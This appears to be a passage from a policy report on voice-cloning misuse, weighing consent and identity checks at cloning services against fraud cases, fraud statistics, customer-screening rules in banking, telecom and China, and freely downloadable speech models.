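The protection also held up fairly well against attempts to undo it. After noise removal, similarity on two open-source systems averaged about 0.25 or less. Similarity averaged 0.07 for protected recordings played through a laptop and recorded on a phone a meter away, compared with 0.49 for unprotected recordings played and recorded the same way.

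The protection lowers sound quality. On a standard scale that runs up to 4.5, the protected recordings scored between 1.9 and 2.3, while watermarked speech in Juvela's tests scored above 4. A podcaster might not accept that loss. Cloning companies could also train future systems to ignore such disturbances, and a recording that is already public cannot be altered. The protection does not help the man in the wedding video, because someone else filmed and posted it.

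### Identity documents

The measurements so far do not cover who the customer is. An automated identity check typically asks for a photograph of a passport or driving license and a selfie. Software judges whether the document looks genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether the selfie shows a live person. The check can make the same two kinds of error as before, accepting a forged document or rejecting a genuine one that is worn or unfamiliar. Some honest customers also have no suitable document.

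Automated checks generally cost from under a dollar to a few dollars. At the invented values used earlier, a $2 check on every clone was never worthwhile. But a provider needs to check identity only once per account, whereas it needs consent for each new voice. For a customer who makes ten clones, a $2 identity check comes to $0.20 per clone.

Estimating how many misusers an identity check stops is much harder. Laboratory tests can measure how often software accepts a forged passport, but not how many fraudsters give up when a site asks for a passport, use a stolen identity, or pay someone else to open the account.

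Consent and identity checks would reinforce each other when people clone their own voices. If the speaker says her name in the consent sentence and the same name is on her document, the provider has linked the account to the voice. When the speaker is someone other than the customer, as in most dubbing, the provider would need documents from both people to make that link.

### Consent that a recording can't establish

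Even a check that never misidentified a voice would show only that the right person said the right words. An employee may read the consent sentence because her manager told her to, and a man with dementia may read it perfectly without understanding what he has agreed to. A laboratory test would count both as correct acceptances, because researchers score only whether the check identified the speaker correctly.

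Deception is probably more common. Paul Lehrman, whom Lovo's staff allegedly misled about the purpose of his recordings, would have passed any speaker match or live-speech test because he was the speaker. Only the wording of a consent sentence could have warned him. One reader of Hugging Face's article described getting suspicious requests for voice recordings from near strangers. Another replied that a consent sentence at least makes the purpose of such a request obvious.

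Consent can also lapse or be withdrawn. A narrator who agrees to one audiobook has not agreed to the sequel, and an actor may want to withdraw after seeing what a studio does with her voice. A check during cloning cannot catch either problem, so the provider would have to tell the speaker which account holds the clone and let her have it deleted.

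## What incident records and fraud figures show

A consent check prevents harm only if the person misusing a voice goes to a service that runs one. Measuring how often that happens requires knowing which tool made each clone. Investigators have identified the tool in a handful of famous cases but not in most others, and the agencies that publish national fraud totals do not collect this information.

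### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

Pindrop, a company that sells voice fraud detection, cut a 39-second recording into short segments, compared them with the output of more than 100 speech generators, and concluded with over 99 percent confidence that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. Within a week of the calls, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

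About a month later, Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, revealed to NBC News that he had made the clip. He said the job took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, and that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 without explaining how he would use the audio. Kramer admitted ordering the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls.

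The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, and the telephone carrier settled with the agency. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Carpenter.

A live consent reading would have stopped Carpenter, because Biden would not have given him one. A block on famous voices, like the one ElevenLabs had later that year, would also have stopped him. An identity check would probably have made little difference, since Carpenter says he did not know he was doing anything he needed to hide.

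The case was also unusually easy to solve because the voice was famous, thousands of people got the call, news outlets had a recording, and the man who made it talked to a reporter.

### A principal, a station announcer and a train voice

In the same month, a recording spread around a high school near Baltimore in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and accused him of faking the recording with voice cloning software. Sharma and colleagues treat the case as a threat to physical safety, because a forged quotation can turn a community against someone it knows. In 2025 Darien accepted a plea deal without admitting guilt and received four months in jail.

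Detectives found Darien by tracing the email account that sent the clip, and they have not publicly named the cloning tool. If he used an online service, a live-reading requirement would have forced him to get his boss to recite a consent sentence. An identity check might also have deterred him, because a coworker of the victim has more to fear from leaving his name than a fraudster on another continent does.

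Phil Sayer, who recorded "Mind the gap" announcements for the London Underground, died in 2016. His widow, Elinor Hamilton, later had his voice cloned so that a rail operator could add to his existing announcements. Hamilton writes in *I Think I'm A Clone Now* that ElevenLabs required his death certificate, proof that she was his next of kin, and her reasons for wanting the clone. The company keeps the clone in a folder that only the family can open.

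In 2026 she found a second clone of him on Fish Audio, a consumer service. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The Deepfake Watchlist* that someone had uploaded it by ticking a box. Users had generated speech with it more than a thousand times, and it was still listed in late June. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which competes with Fish Audio and sells detection software, so he has an interest in the story, though he is summarizing a British radio station's reporting.

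ElevenLabs asked for Sayer's death certificate before making a clone. Fish Audio asked for it before taking one down, and Hamilton did not want to send a private document to strangers. ElevenLabs' procedure suggests that a provider can check documents instead of a live reading when the person to be cloned is dead. The same procedure at Fish Audio would very likely have stopped the upload.

Neither kind of check would have helped Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, because the provider already had her recordings and the dispute is about what her contract allowed. LBC reported that "Iona", the synthetic announcer on ScotRail trains, is based on recordings she made in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech company. She says she signed over her rights to the recordings under standard terms but could not have agreed to a use of AI that did not yet exist.

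### Fraud cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, callers used what sounded like the voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Italian police traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it. They did so without identifying the software the callers used, which is still publicly unknown.

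That July, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call from a sobbing woman who sounded like her daughter and said she had caused a car crash. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in bail, which Brightwell handed to a courier in cash. Her family believes the callers cloned the daughter's voice from online videos. They may be right, but the main evidence is that Brightwell recognized the voice. It is hard to tell one young woman's crying from another's, and swindlers ran this scam with live actors long before cloning software existed.

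Scammers also use the voices of famous people. In August 2026 Australia's financial regulator warned about a video that put a synthetic voice on real footage of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to promote a fake trading platform. *How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports combined losses of A$7.4 million linked to Albanese and ten other public figures whom scammers often impersonate, but that total does not show how much came from the synthetic voice. In England the same month, IBTimes UK's *'Elon Musk' Scam Targets Woman on WhatsApp With AI-Generated Voice Messages* (2026) described a fake Musk who sent voice notes and asked for gift cards.

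| Case | Tool | Would a consent check have stopped it? | Would an identity check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | ElevenLabs | Yes | Probably not |
| Baltimore principal | Not public | Yes, on a service that ran one | Possibly |
| Phil Sayer | Fish Audio | Yes, using documents | Possibly |
| "Iona" | ReadSpeaker | No | No |
| Crosetto's voice | Unknown | Only if the callers used such a service | Only if they had no false documents |
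| Brightwell | Unknown; cloning unproven | Unknown | Unknown |
| Albanese video | Unknown | Only if the scammers used such a service | Only if they had no false documents |

The voice cloning tool is known in three of the seven cases, and none of those three involved stealing money. In the cases most relevant to fraud, nobody knows whether a provider was involved.

### What the fraud totals count

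People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, and these scams made up almost a third of all fraud reports (FTC, 2026). The FTC gives no figure for cloned voices. Its total covers scams by anyone who pretends to be someone else, whether by text, email, search result or phone, though campaigners often quote such totals as evidence about voice cloning. Some of the costliest scams start with a fake security alert, often one that appears to come from a bank, and a scammer can pose as a bank's fraud department without cloning a particular person's voice.

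Imposters posing as businesses and government agencies account for about $1.9 billion of the $3.5 billion. The remaining $1.6 billion, roughly, covers all other imposters and would include those posing as relatives.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. That year's report was the first to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The table gives figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

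| Category | Reported losses, 2025 |
|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| Of these, investment scams | $632 million |
| Of these, business email compromise | $30 million |
| Of these, confidence and romance scams | $19 million |
| "Distress" scams that imitate a loved one in trouble | Over $5 million |

The $893 million can include losses that did not involve voice cloning, because a complaint counts as "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. Someone who lost money to a chatbot's investment pitch would qualify, as would someone who bought shares in a nonexistent AI company. About 74 percent of the losses came from complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency.

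The figure could also be too low, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. The FBI infers that many victims miss AI's role from the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion that investment scams cost in total. The gap is just as consistent with most investment scams involving no AI.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The FBI says that every complaint has exactly one crime type, but the listed types account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints and about $799 million of the losses. The remaining $95 million is about 19 times the total losses for distress scams.

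That figure, "over $5 million", is the closest thing to an official count of losses to cloned voices, but it is rough. The FBI describes distress scams as ones where criminals use cloning to mimic a relative, but doesn't explain how it separated cloned voices from human impressions, or whether it tried. Cloned voices also appear in other categories, such as calls in which a fake executive asks an employee to wire money. The FBI had no AI label before 2025, so the figures can't be used to measure a trend.

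Even an exact figure would not be enough to calculate p, the chance that an unchecked clone leads to a loss. At the invented loss of $15,000 per victim, $5 million is about 330 victims. That would match the invented rate of one loss per 10,000 clones if people had made 3.3 million clones that year. But providers don't routinely publish how many clones their customers make, and many victims never report a loss, so the true rate could be far higher or lower than the invented one.

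OECD's *UK Celebrities Launch Campaign Against AI Voice Cloning Amid Rising Scams* (2026) repeats a claim that voice cloning scams have targeted 28 percent of British adults, which would be around 15 million people. The figure, which British campaigners rely on, comes from a 2024 poll of about 3,000 people for Starling Bank. A poll can show that many people believe they have had such a call, but the respondents had no way to check, and anyone who was fooled by a clone and never found out would have answered no.

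### The V.O.I.C.E. study

Sharma and colleagues tried to build a list of harms from evidence instead of from speculation. They published it in April 2026 and drew on three sources:

- 569 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, the FTC and IC3
- 2,221 Reddit posts and comments collected in September and October 2025
- 1,067 reports that 187 people in the United States submitted through a web form that autumn

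The study's incidents came from searching the four databases for words such as "voice" and "clone" and reading each of the 734 results to decide whether it belonged. The study sorts the victims into the general public (235), high-profile people (150), celebrities (112) and voice actors (61). These groups add up to 558 of 569, and the study doesn't account for the other 11.

Two researchers then labeled the harms. They first labeled a fifth of the material separately and reached an agreement score of 0.81, which is good for this kind of work (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They identified 82 specific risks in six broad groups, including fraud, harassment, lost work and damage to elections.

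The list helps show how varied the harms are, but Sharma and colleagues state that it does not measure how common or severe they are. The 1,067 reports come from 187 volunteers, an average of nearly six each, and the form accepted suspected incidents as well as experienced ones. One YouTuber reported a fear of something that had not happened yet.

The study is still the best available source on voice workers, who made up 96 of the 187. The team contacted them through the National Association of Voice Actors, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Their accounts describe incidents that fraud statistics would miss. One actor said that modders had put her game character's voice through an AI generator to make pornography. Another said that a studio had cloned her voice to fix lines from an earlier session instead of paying her to re-record them. Several described agents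 who ask for suspiciously long auditions, which they believe are meant to collect voice samples.

A consent check could have stopped the modders if they had used a service that ran one. It could also have alerted the second actor to the studio's plan, because the studio would have needed her to read a sentence. It would not catch an agent who stores auditions for later, at least until somebody tried to clone voices from them.

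### Clones that nobody traces

Most of the 569 incidents involved what Sharma and colleagues call "unknown deepfake technology", which they see as a sign that perpetrators use anonymous, unregulated platforms to avoid being traced. The tools may also be unknown because no one analyzed the calls. Identifying a tool requires a recording and a reason to pay for the analysis, and a family that gets a fake call asking for bail money usually has neither. The tool would then be unknown even if it came from a well-known company.

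The list of providers linked to known incidents is skewed toward those that are easier to trace. ElevenLabs appears often in the study, along with smaller services such as Uberduck and Jammable. Weak checks may be part of the reason, but ElevenLabs also has many customers, and forensic firms know what its audio sounds like. A provider that keeps good records and suspends the right account will also be named in the news, while one that keeps no records may never be named. Ranking providers by known incidents would therefore penalize some of them for being traceable.

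The databases also count news coverage, and one event can produce many stories while thousands of others produce none. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, logged the launch of the British actors' campaign against voice cloning as an incident because the article mentioned scams. Sharma and colleagues filtered out entries by hand, but an unfiltered count of entries per year partly measures journalists' interest.

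IC3 could improve its data fairly cheaply by asking on its complaint form whether the victim recognized a particular person's voice and whether a recording exists. A voicemail is enough for a forensic comparison like Pindrop's. Testing even a few hundred recordings a year would give the first rough estimate of how many distress calls use synthetic speech, and how many of those come from a service that could have screened the customer.

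## Customer screening where it is already required

American banks have had to identify account holders for more than twenty years, and in 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered telephone companies to know their customers. Since January 2023, China has required companies that offer synthetic voices and faces to verify their users. In 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out cloud servers.

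| | US banks | US telephone companies | US cloud companies (proposal) | Synthetic media in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must identify themselves? | Anyone opening an account | New and renewing customers | Foreign customers | Users |
| What does the company check? | Name, birth date, address, ID number, terrorist lists | Its own choice | Name, address, payment, email, phone, internet addresses | Phone number, ID number or company code |
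| How long does it keep records? | Five years after the account closes | No set period | Two years after the account closes | Logs for at least six months |
| Who enforces the rule? | Treasury and bank regulators | FCC | Commerce Department | Internet regulator, police and industry ministry |
| What does failure cost? | Fines, sometimes billions of dollars | Fines, or a ban from the network | Fines or prosecution | Fines, suspension or closure |

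### Banks

A bank must collect a customer's details before it opens an account. Americans give a taxpayer number, and foreigners can give a passport number instead. The bank must then confirm the details within a reasonable time, using documents or other sources such as a credit bureau, and compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) summarizes these rules because the agency regards them as a good model for telephone companies.

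Banks also have to monitor their customers' transactions. If a transaction of $5,000 or more looks criminal, the bank must report it to the Treasury, generally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. The report mainly helps investigators. It doesn't stop the payment, and the money may have left the country weeks before the bank files it.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money laundering offenses and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored. Identity rules achieve little when the staff who apply them have a reason to ignore violations. One launderer who moved more than $470 million through the bank gave its employees gift cards worth over $57,000.

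### Telephone companies and the Lingo settlement

The telephone rule is much vaguer. A company that puts calls onto the network must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. The FCC lets each company choose its own methods.

Lingo Telecom carried the Biden robocall for its customer Life Corporation, a Texas political marketing firm hired by Steve Kramer, who ordered the calls. American carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to calls, which vouches for the number the recipient sees. The highest grade, A, means the carrier knows the customer and the customer has the right to use the number. CyberScoop reported that Lingo gave the calls an A, although the number belonged to a former party official.

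Lingo knew its customer fairly well. It had checked Life Corporation before and had done business with it for 16 years, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But it accepted Life Corporation's assurances that Life Corporation identified its own customers and verified their numbers, and did not check for itself whether anyone had the right to use the number in this case. A cloning provider would make the same mistake if it verified a reseller's identity but took the reseller's word about the speaker's consent.

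In its FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the agency proposed a $2 million penalty. Formally the charge was that Lingo had signed the calls incorrectly, and the FCC blamed that on its poor customer checks. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and a compliance plan, as Mintz (2024), another law firm, reported. It agreed to collect records from business customers that prove:

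- their legal name, place of formation and good standing
- their tax or registration number
- their physical address and a working telephone number
- what they sell, with a website, shop or other sign of a real business

It also has to record who is authorized to act for the customer. A real company like Life Corporation could probably have supplied all of this information. The missing check was on the number, and the former party official was the person who could have resolved it.

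### What the FCC wants to add

In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a much more specific rule. Telephone companies would have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government ID number and a second telephone number, and keep the records for four years after the customer left. High-volume customers would also have to state what they wanted the service for. The agency rejected a request to let one company rely on checks that another had done, because it feared this would create a loophole.

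The FCC also proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call. Lingo told the agency it had carried 3,978 of the robocalls, so its base fine would have been about $10 million, ten times what it paid.

The comment period ended on July 27, according to *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* (Sood, 2026), and the FCC has apparently not adopted the rule. In November it instead tightened control of the companies that connect callers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet calling companies will need new security certifications before they can get American phone numbers directly. The FCC also barred several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to those numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

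### The unfinished rule for cloud computing

Hackers can rent an American server under a false name, attack from it and abandon the account. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department published its proposal three years later. It would have required companies to verify each foreign customer, find out who really owned any corporate customer, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Based on an order by President Biden, it would also have required reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

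Two features of the proposal are relevant to voice cloning. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a duty aimed at foreign customers would have burdened all customers. A company with an approved program for detecting and stopping abuse could also have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

The department took comments until the end of April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own order in place, and no final rule appears to have followed. Others could copy the proposal's design, but there is therefore no evidence of how it would have worked.

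### China's deep synthesis rules

China's rules are the only ones of the four that cover cloning services directly. They apply to "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for generated or altered text, images, video and sound. A provider must verify users through a phone number, a national ID number or a company's registration code, and may not let unverified users publish. The check is easy for the provider because Chinese phone numbers are already linked to identity documents.

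China's rules also require a provider that offers face or voice editing to prompt its customers to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The provider only has to give the reminder, so a ticked box with a suitable warning might be enough. That would leave speakers in China with roughly the protection that Consumer Reports found inadequate at four American services.

Under later rules, in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public are legally responsible, as content producers, for what their systems generate. This is roughly the opposite of the immunity American companies claim under Section 230. Since September 2025 they have also had to label synthetic audio, audibly and in the file's metadata. A customer can ask for audio without the audible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least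 six months.

Chinese regulators enforce these rules. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, began a campaign against AI misuse whose targets included tools that clone voices without permission. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed about 960,000 items. Those totals combine many kinds of violation, so they don't show how many cloning services had failed to verify users or how many unauthorized clones got through.

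An early criminal case shows a gap in identity checks. In May 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man accused of using ChatGPT to invent a story about a fatal train crash. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so no Chinese AI provider had checked his identity. Police found him through the accounts that had posted the story.

### Asking for anonymous companies

The best test of how well businesses check their customers comes from company-formation agents, which set up shell companies for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. A shell company does no business of its own but can hold a bank account and hide its owner. The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, require that every company be traceable to the person who really owns it.

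Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether agents follow that standard. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as consultants who wanted a company and emailed 3,773 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions, writing to each agent twice, at least three months apart. In each email they gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked the price and which identity documents the agent needed. The team randomly varied the consultant's nationality and parts of the text, so that some customers looked riskier than others (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022).

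| Agent's response | All emails | Emails to US agents |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 2,336 |
| Refusal | 747 | 324 |
| Asked for photo ID | 1,418 | 62 |
| Asked for no ID | 616 | 274 |
| Total | 7,146 | 2,996 |

Twenty-two percent of the replies offered a company without asking for any identification. In the United States the figure was over 40 percent. About half of the agents who asked for ID would have accepted an uncertified copy, which the researchers counted as partial compliance.

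The result is harder to interpret because many agents did not reply. Some may have ignored the email because it looked suspicious, which would be a form of screening. But agents refused risky customers about as often as safe ones, so the researchers think suspicion explains only a minority of the missing replies. Many American agents probably did not reply because they serve only local clients.

The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 11 agents worldwide before one offered an untraceable company. The average was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and more than 25 in offshore financial centers, which have the worse reputation. If each email had an independent 8.6 percent chance of success, writing to 30 agents would give a customer a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. A patient buyer can therefore still get around a rule that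 most sellers follow.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that compliance fell when customers offered to pay a premium, while mentioning international law had no significant effect. Fraudsters can easily offer extra money, so a provider's sales staff should not decide on exceptions.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two groups of agents differed, so compliance may not have worsened, but it showed no visible improvement after a decade of stricter laws. Across countries, the strength of the law in 2010 explained only 17 percent of the variation in how well agents complied. A related experiment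 found that banks also paid little attention to how risky a customer looked.

In 2021, FATF's president complained that most banks and companies "take a basic tick-box approach". Cloning providers could do the same, as Speechify's unchecked reading step suggests.

### What screening costs and whom it turns away

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks that favors lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks about their compliance work in 2017. The banks' software raised about 16 million alerts, and staff filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, one for every 25 alerts. At banks that kept count, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. This figure somewhat understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance that year, or $3,750 per report, though the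 money also paid for other checks. A cloning provider that screened scripts for fraud could also face a large number of alerts, with less information about each customer.

Compliance costs small firms proportionally more than large ones. In a study of 11 banks, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the two smallest banks in 2018 and less than 1 percent at the three largest.

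Evidence on wrongly refused customers is much more limited. Another survey by the same office found that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money laundering risk, often those of cash-heavy businesses such as restaurants and shops. The survey could not show how many of those customers were honest.

Critics of the FCC's proposal note that some people would have trouble passing an ID check. *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), by the digital rights groups CDT and EPIC, cites research finding that nearly 29 million voting-age citizens lack a valid driver's license and more than 7 million, or about 3 percent, have no current government photo ID. If 3 percent of honest cloning customers failed an ID check and each lost $20 of value, the loss would average $0.60 per customer, on top of the price of the check. The true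 failure rate is probably lower, because people who buy software subscriptions are more likely than average to have ID.

Stored customer documents can be exposed in a data breach. CDT and EPIC cite a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people. Many small cloning companies would have weaker security than a national carrier.

In 2009, Mexico began requiring every mobile phone customer to be registered. It repealed the requirement about three years later, after a review found that it had not helped to prevent or solve crimes. Criminals can use a stolen phone or one registered to someone else.

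### Which customers to check

Consumer groups disagree about screening telephone customers, and their disagreement is relevant to voice cloning. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) urges the FCC to abandon the proposal, noting that many illegal robocalls come from overseas. CDT and EPIC add that foreign fraud operations can probably produce false documents.

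The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which Consumer Reports joined, answer that false documents still cost money, expose the user to further criminal charges and give the company a reason to close the account. But the center wants the checks only where they are likely to matter. It supports them for internet calling, which lets one person place thousands of simultaneous calls from false numbers, and for bulk sales of prepaid lines. It opposes them for ordinary prepaid phones, because people who are homeless or fleeing an abuser may have no other way to call for help.

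The center argues that anyone who uses internet calling has a broadband connection and so can use an anonymous messaging app instead. Similarly, an identity check limited to voice cloning would leave an alternative for people who need anonymity, since they can usually narrate a video in a stock voice. A stock voice would not be enough for people who want their own lost voice back, but they seldom need to be anonymous to the provider.

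Usage volume is a poor guide to risk in voice cloning, however. An illegal robocall campaign needs thousands of calls, but a scammer posing as a relative who needs bail money needs only one clone and perhaps a minute of speech, so his usage looks like a hobbyist's. Providers would do better to look for new accounts that clone other people's voices, and for uses that differ from the one the customer described.

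Fines per call would also work less well for voice cloning providers than for phone carriers. Suppose a provider owed $2,500 for every clone used in a fraud, and one clone in 10,000 led to a fraud, as in the earlier invented example. Even if investigators traced every case, the fine would average $0.25 per clone, half the cost of a $0.50 check. The same fine is a serious threat to a carrier that lets through thousands of illegal calls.

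### The speaker's consent

Banks must identify the person who opens an account, and American cloud companies would have had to do the same under a proposed rule. Neither has to ask whether anyone else agrees to what the customer is doing. China's requirement that providers prompt customers to obtain consent and the A-level attestation for phone calls come closer, since both concern a right that may belong to someone else. In practice, a Chinese provider can rely on its customer's word, as Lingo did when it gave calls an A-level attestation.

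A carrier could look up who holds a phone number because a company assigned it. Since no one assigns voices, a voice cloning provider has no register to consult and has to ask the speaker.

Regulators can borrow the method Findley and colleagues used to test whether providers screen their customers, which relied on ordinary email accounts and scripted requests. A regulator could do the same with cloning services, using recordings of volunteers who had agreed to the test but would not read any consent sentence. Testing every service it could find would give a failure rate for the market, which the Consumer Reports test could not. Repeating the test each year would show whether a new rule had changed anything.

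The National Consumer Law Center objects to a safe harbor because it fears that telephone companies would do the listed steps and stop investigating. A safe harbor that depended on passing unannounced tests would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, though a provider might still learn to recognize the testers.

### Tracing callers and stopping them

Investigators can trace a phone call without a recording, because each carrier knows which company handed it the call. American carriers must answer traceback requests within 24 hours. On November 13, 2026, the FCC banned eight companies that had repeatedly failed to do so and gave other providers two days to stop accepting their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). In the Biden case, New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named Life Corporation and Lingo 16 days after the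 calls.

Tracing a clone is harder because it requires a saved recording, a forensic analysis and a service that still has its records. Identity checks at cloning providers would therefore help most when a clip is public, as with the nurse's false confession. After a private call, the telephone records are usually more useful for tracing the caller.

Tracing the account also does little to deter a caller abroad who opened it with a stolen passport, because he loses only the account and the victim has already handed over the money.

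Consent checks can stop such a caller without anyone having to find him, but only at services that run them. The shell company figures suggest that a determined buyer tries several sellers, and cloning services are easier to try than company agents because most of them respond immediately. Identity records are less affected by this problem, because one service's records can be enough to identify an offender who used it, whatever its competitors do.

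## Downloadable models and the limits of screening

A fraudster rejected by every cloning service can download a model and clone the voice on his own computer. No company then sees the recording, the text or the finished audio, so none can ask whether the speaker agreed. The effect of a screening duty depends heavily on how many misusers would switch to downloaded models.

### What anyone can download

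An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, for others to run. The table lists five speech models released since 2025.

| Model | Developer and release | License | Recording needed | Parameters | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox | Resemble AI, 2025 | MIT | About 6 seconds | 0.5 billion | Watermark |
| VibeVoice 7B | Microsoft, August 2025 | MIT | A clip of each speaker | 7 billion | Watermark and spoken disclaimer |
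| Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba, January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 3 seconds | 1.7 billion | No consent check |
| Voxtral TTS | Mistral, March 2026 | CC BY-NC | 3 seconds | 4 billion | Cloning component left out |
| BanglaBox | Research team, October 2026 | MIT | 3 to 10 seconds | 0.5 billion | Watermark |

The MIT and Apache licenses let anyone copy, change and sell the model. CC BY-NC forbids commercial use, which will not trouble a fraudster.

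Most of these models can run on an ordinary computer. Voxtral works on modern laptops, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026). VibeVoice 7B is a 17.6-gigabyte download, but a compressed version needs only about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

Many people already use such models. In August 2026, the smaller version of the model from Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, had 534,049 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A June copy of the page for Resemble AI's Chatterbox shows about two million. Both counts probably include many automated downloads, so the number of people downloading the models is much smaller.

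### Free models against paid services

Some free models copy a voice almost as closely as the best proprietary systems. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) compares recent models on the same Chinese and English recordings, using software that scores each clone's similarity to the real speaker out of 100. Qwen3-TTS, a free model, averaged 74.5, while Seed-TTS, which ByteDance described in 2024 but never released, averaged 77.8. Qwen3-TTS made fewer mistakes with English words (1.23 percent, against 2.25 percent).

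*Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) compares Voxtral, a model from the French AI company Mistral, with ElevenLabs' models. Voxtral's English clones scored 0.786 for similarity, against 0.484 for ElevenLabs' v3 model. In blind comparisons, listeners preferred Voxtral's clones to those of Flash v2.5, a faster ElevenLabs model, 68.4 percent of the time. The developers ran this test themselves and used only two speakers per language. Unlike the version they tested, the public version of Voxtral cannot clone voices, so the result shows how good a free model could be if a company like Mistral chose to release everything.

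ElevenLabs has since moved on to v4. In listening tests for *HeyGen Voice* (2026), people preferred v4 to Cartesia, a rival service, on every aspect of sound quality, but judged Cartesia's clones closer to the real speaker in 61.6 percent of decided votes. A service can therefore have better sound quality without producing a closer likeness, and someone faking a call from a relative mainly needs likeness.

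A voice also has to stay the same when the speaker shouts or whispers. Listeners rated this for 31 system configurations in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026). Cartesia scored 3.53 out of 5, and Kokoro, a free model with only 82 million parameters, scored 3.50. The study used each system's default voices, so the scores measure how consistent a voice is, not how well a system copies one.

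In some languages a free model may be the better option. In *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), 24 native speakers of Bangla rated the new model's naturalness at 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for Google's service and 4.13 for Microsoft's. Neither service offered cloning in Bangla, so someone who wanted to clone a Bangladeshi voice would have had to go elsewhere whether or not Google checked for consent.

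### Why a provider's checks stay behind

A cloning service combines a model with software that opens accounts, asks for the consent reading, compares voices, screens text and keeps logs. The model's weights only help turn text and a recording into speech. Anyone who downloads them gets a file of numbers and decides what software to run with it.

In 2025, Hugging Face published code for a consent check that starts the cloning model only after the speaker has read the required sentence, and it invites readers to copy and adapt the code. Developers can choose to add the check to a downloaded model, but anyone can run the same model without it.

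Watermarks have a similar weakness. Usually a separate program adds the watermark after the model generates the speech, as with Resemble AI's. A company controls that step when the model runs on its own servers, but a user who downloads the model can skip it. Developers can instead train a model to include the watermark in all its speech. This makes the watermark harder to leave out, but further training can weaken it.

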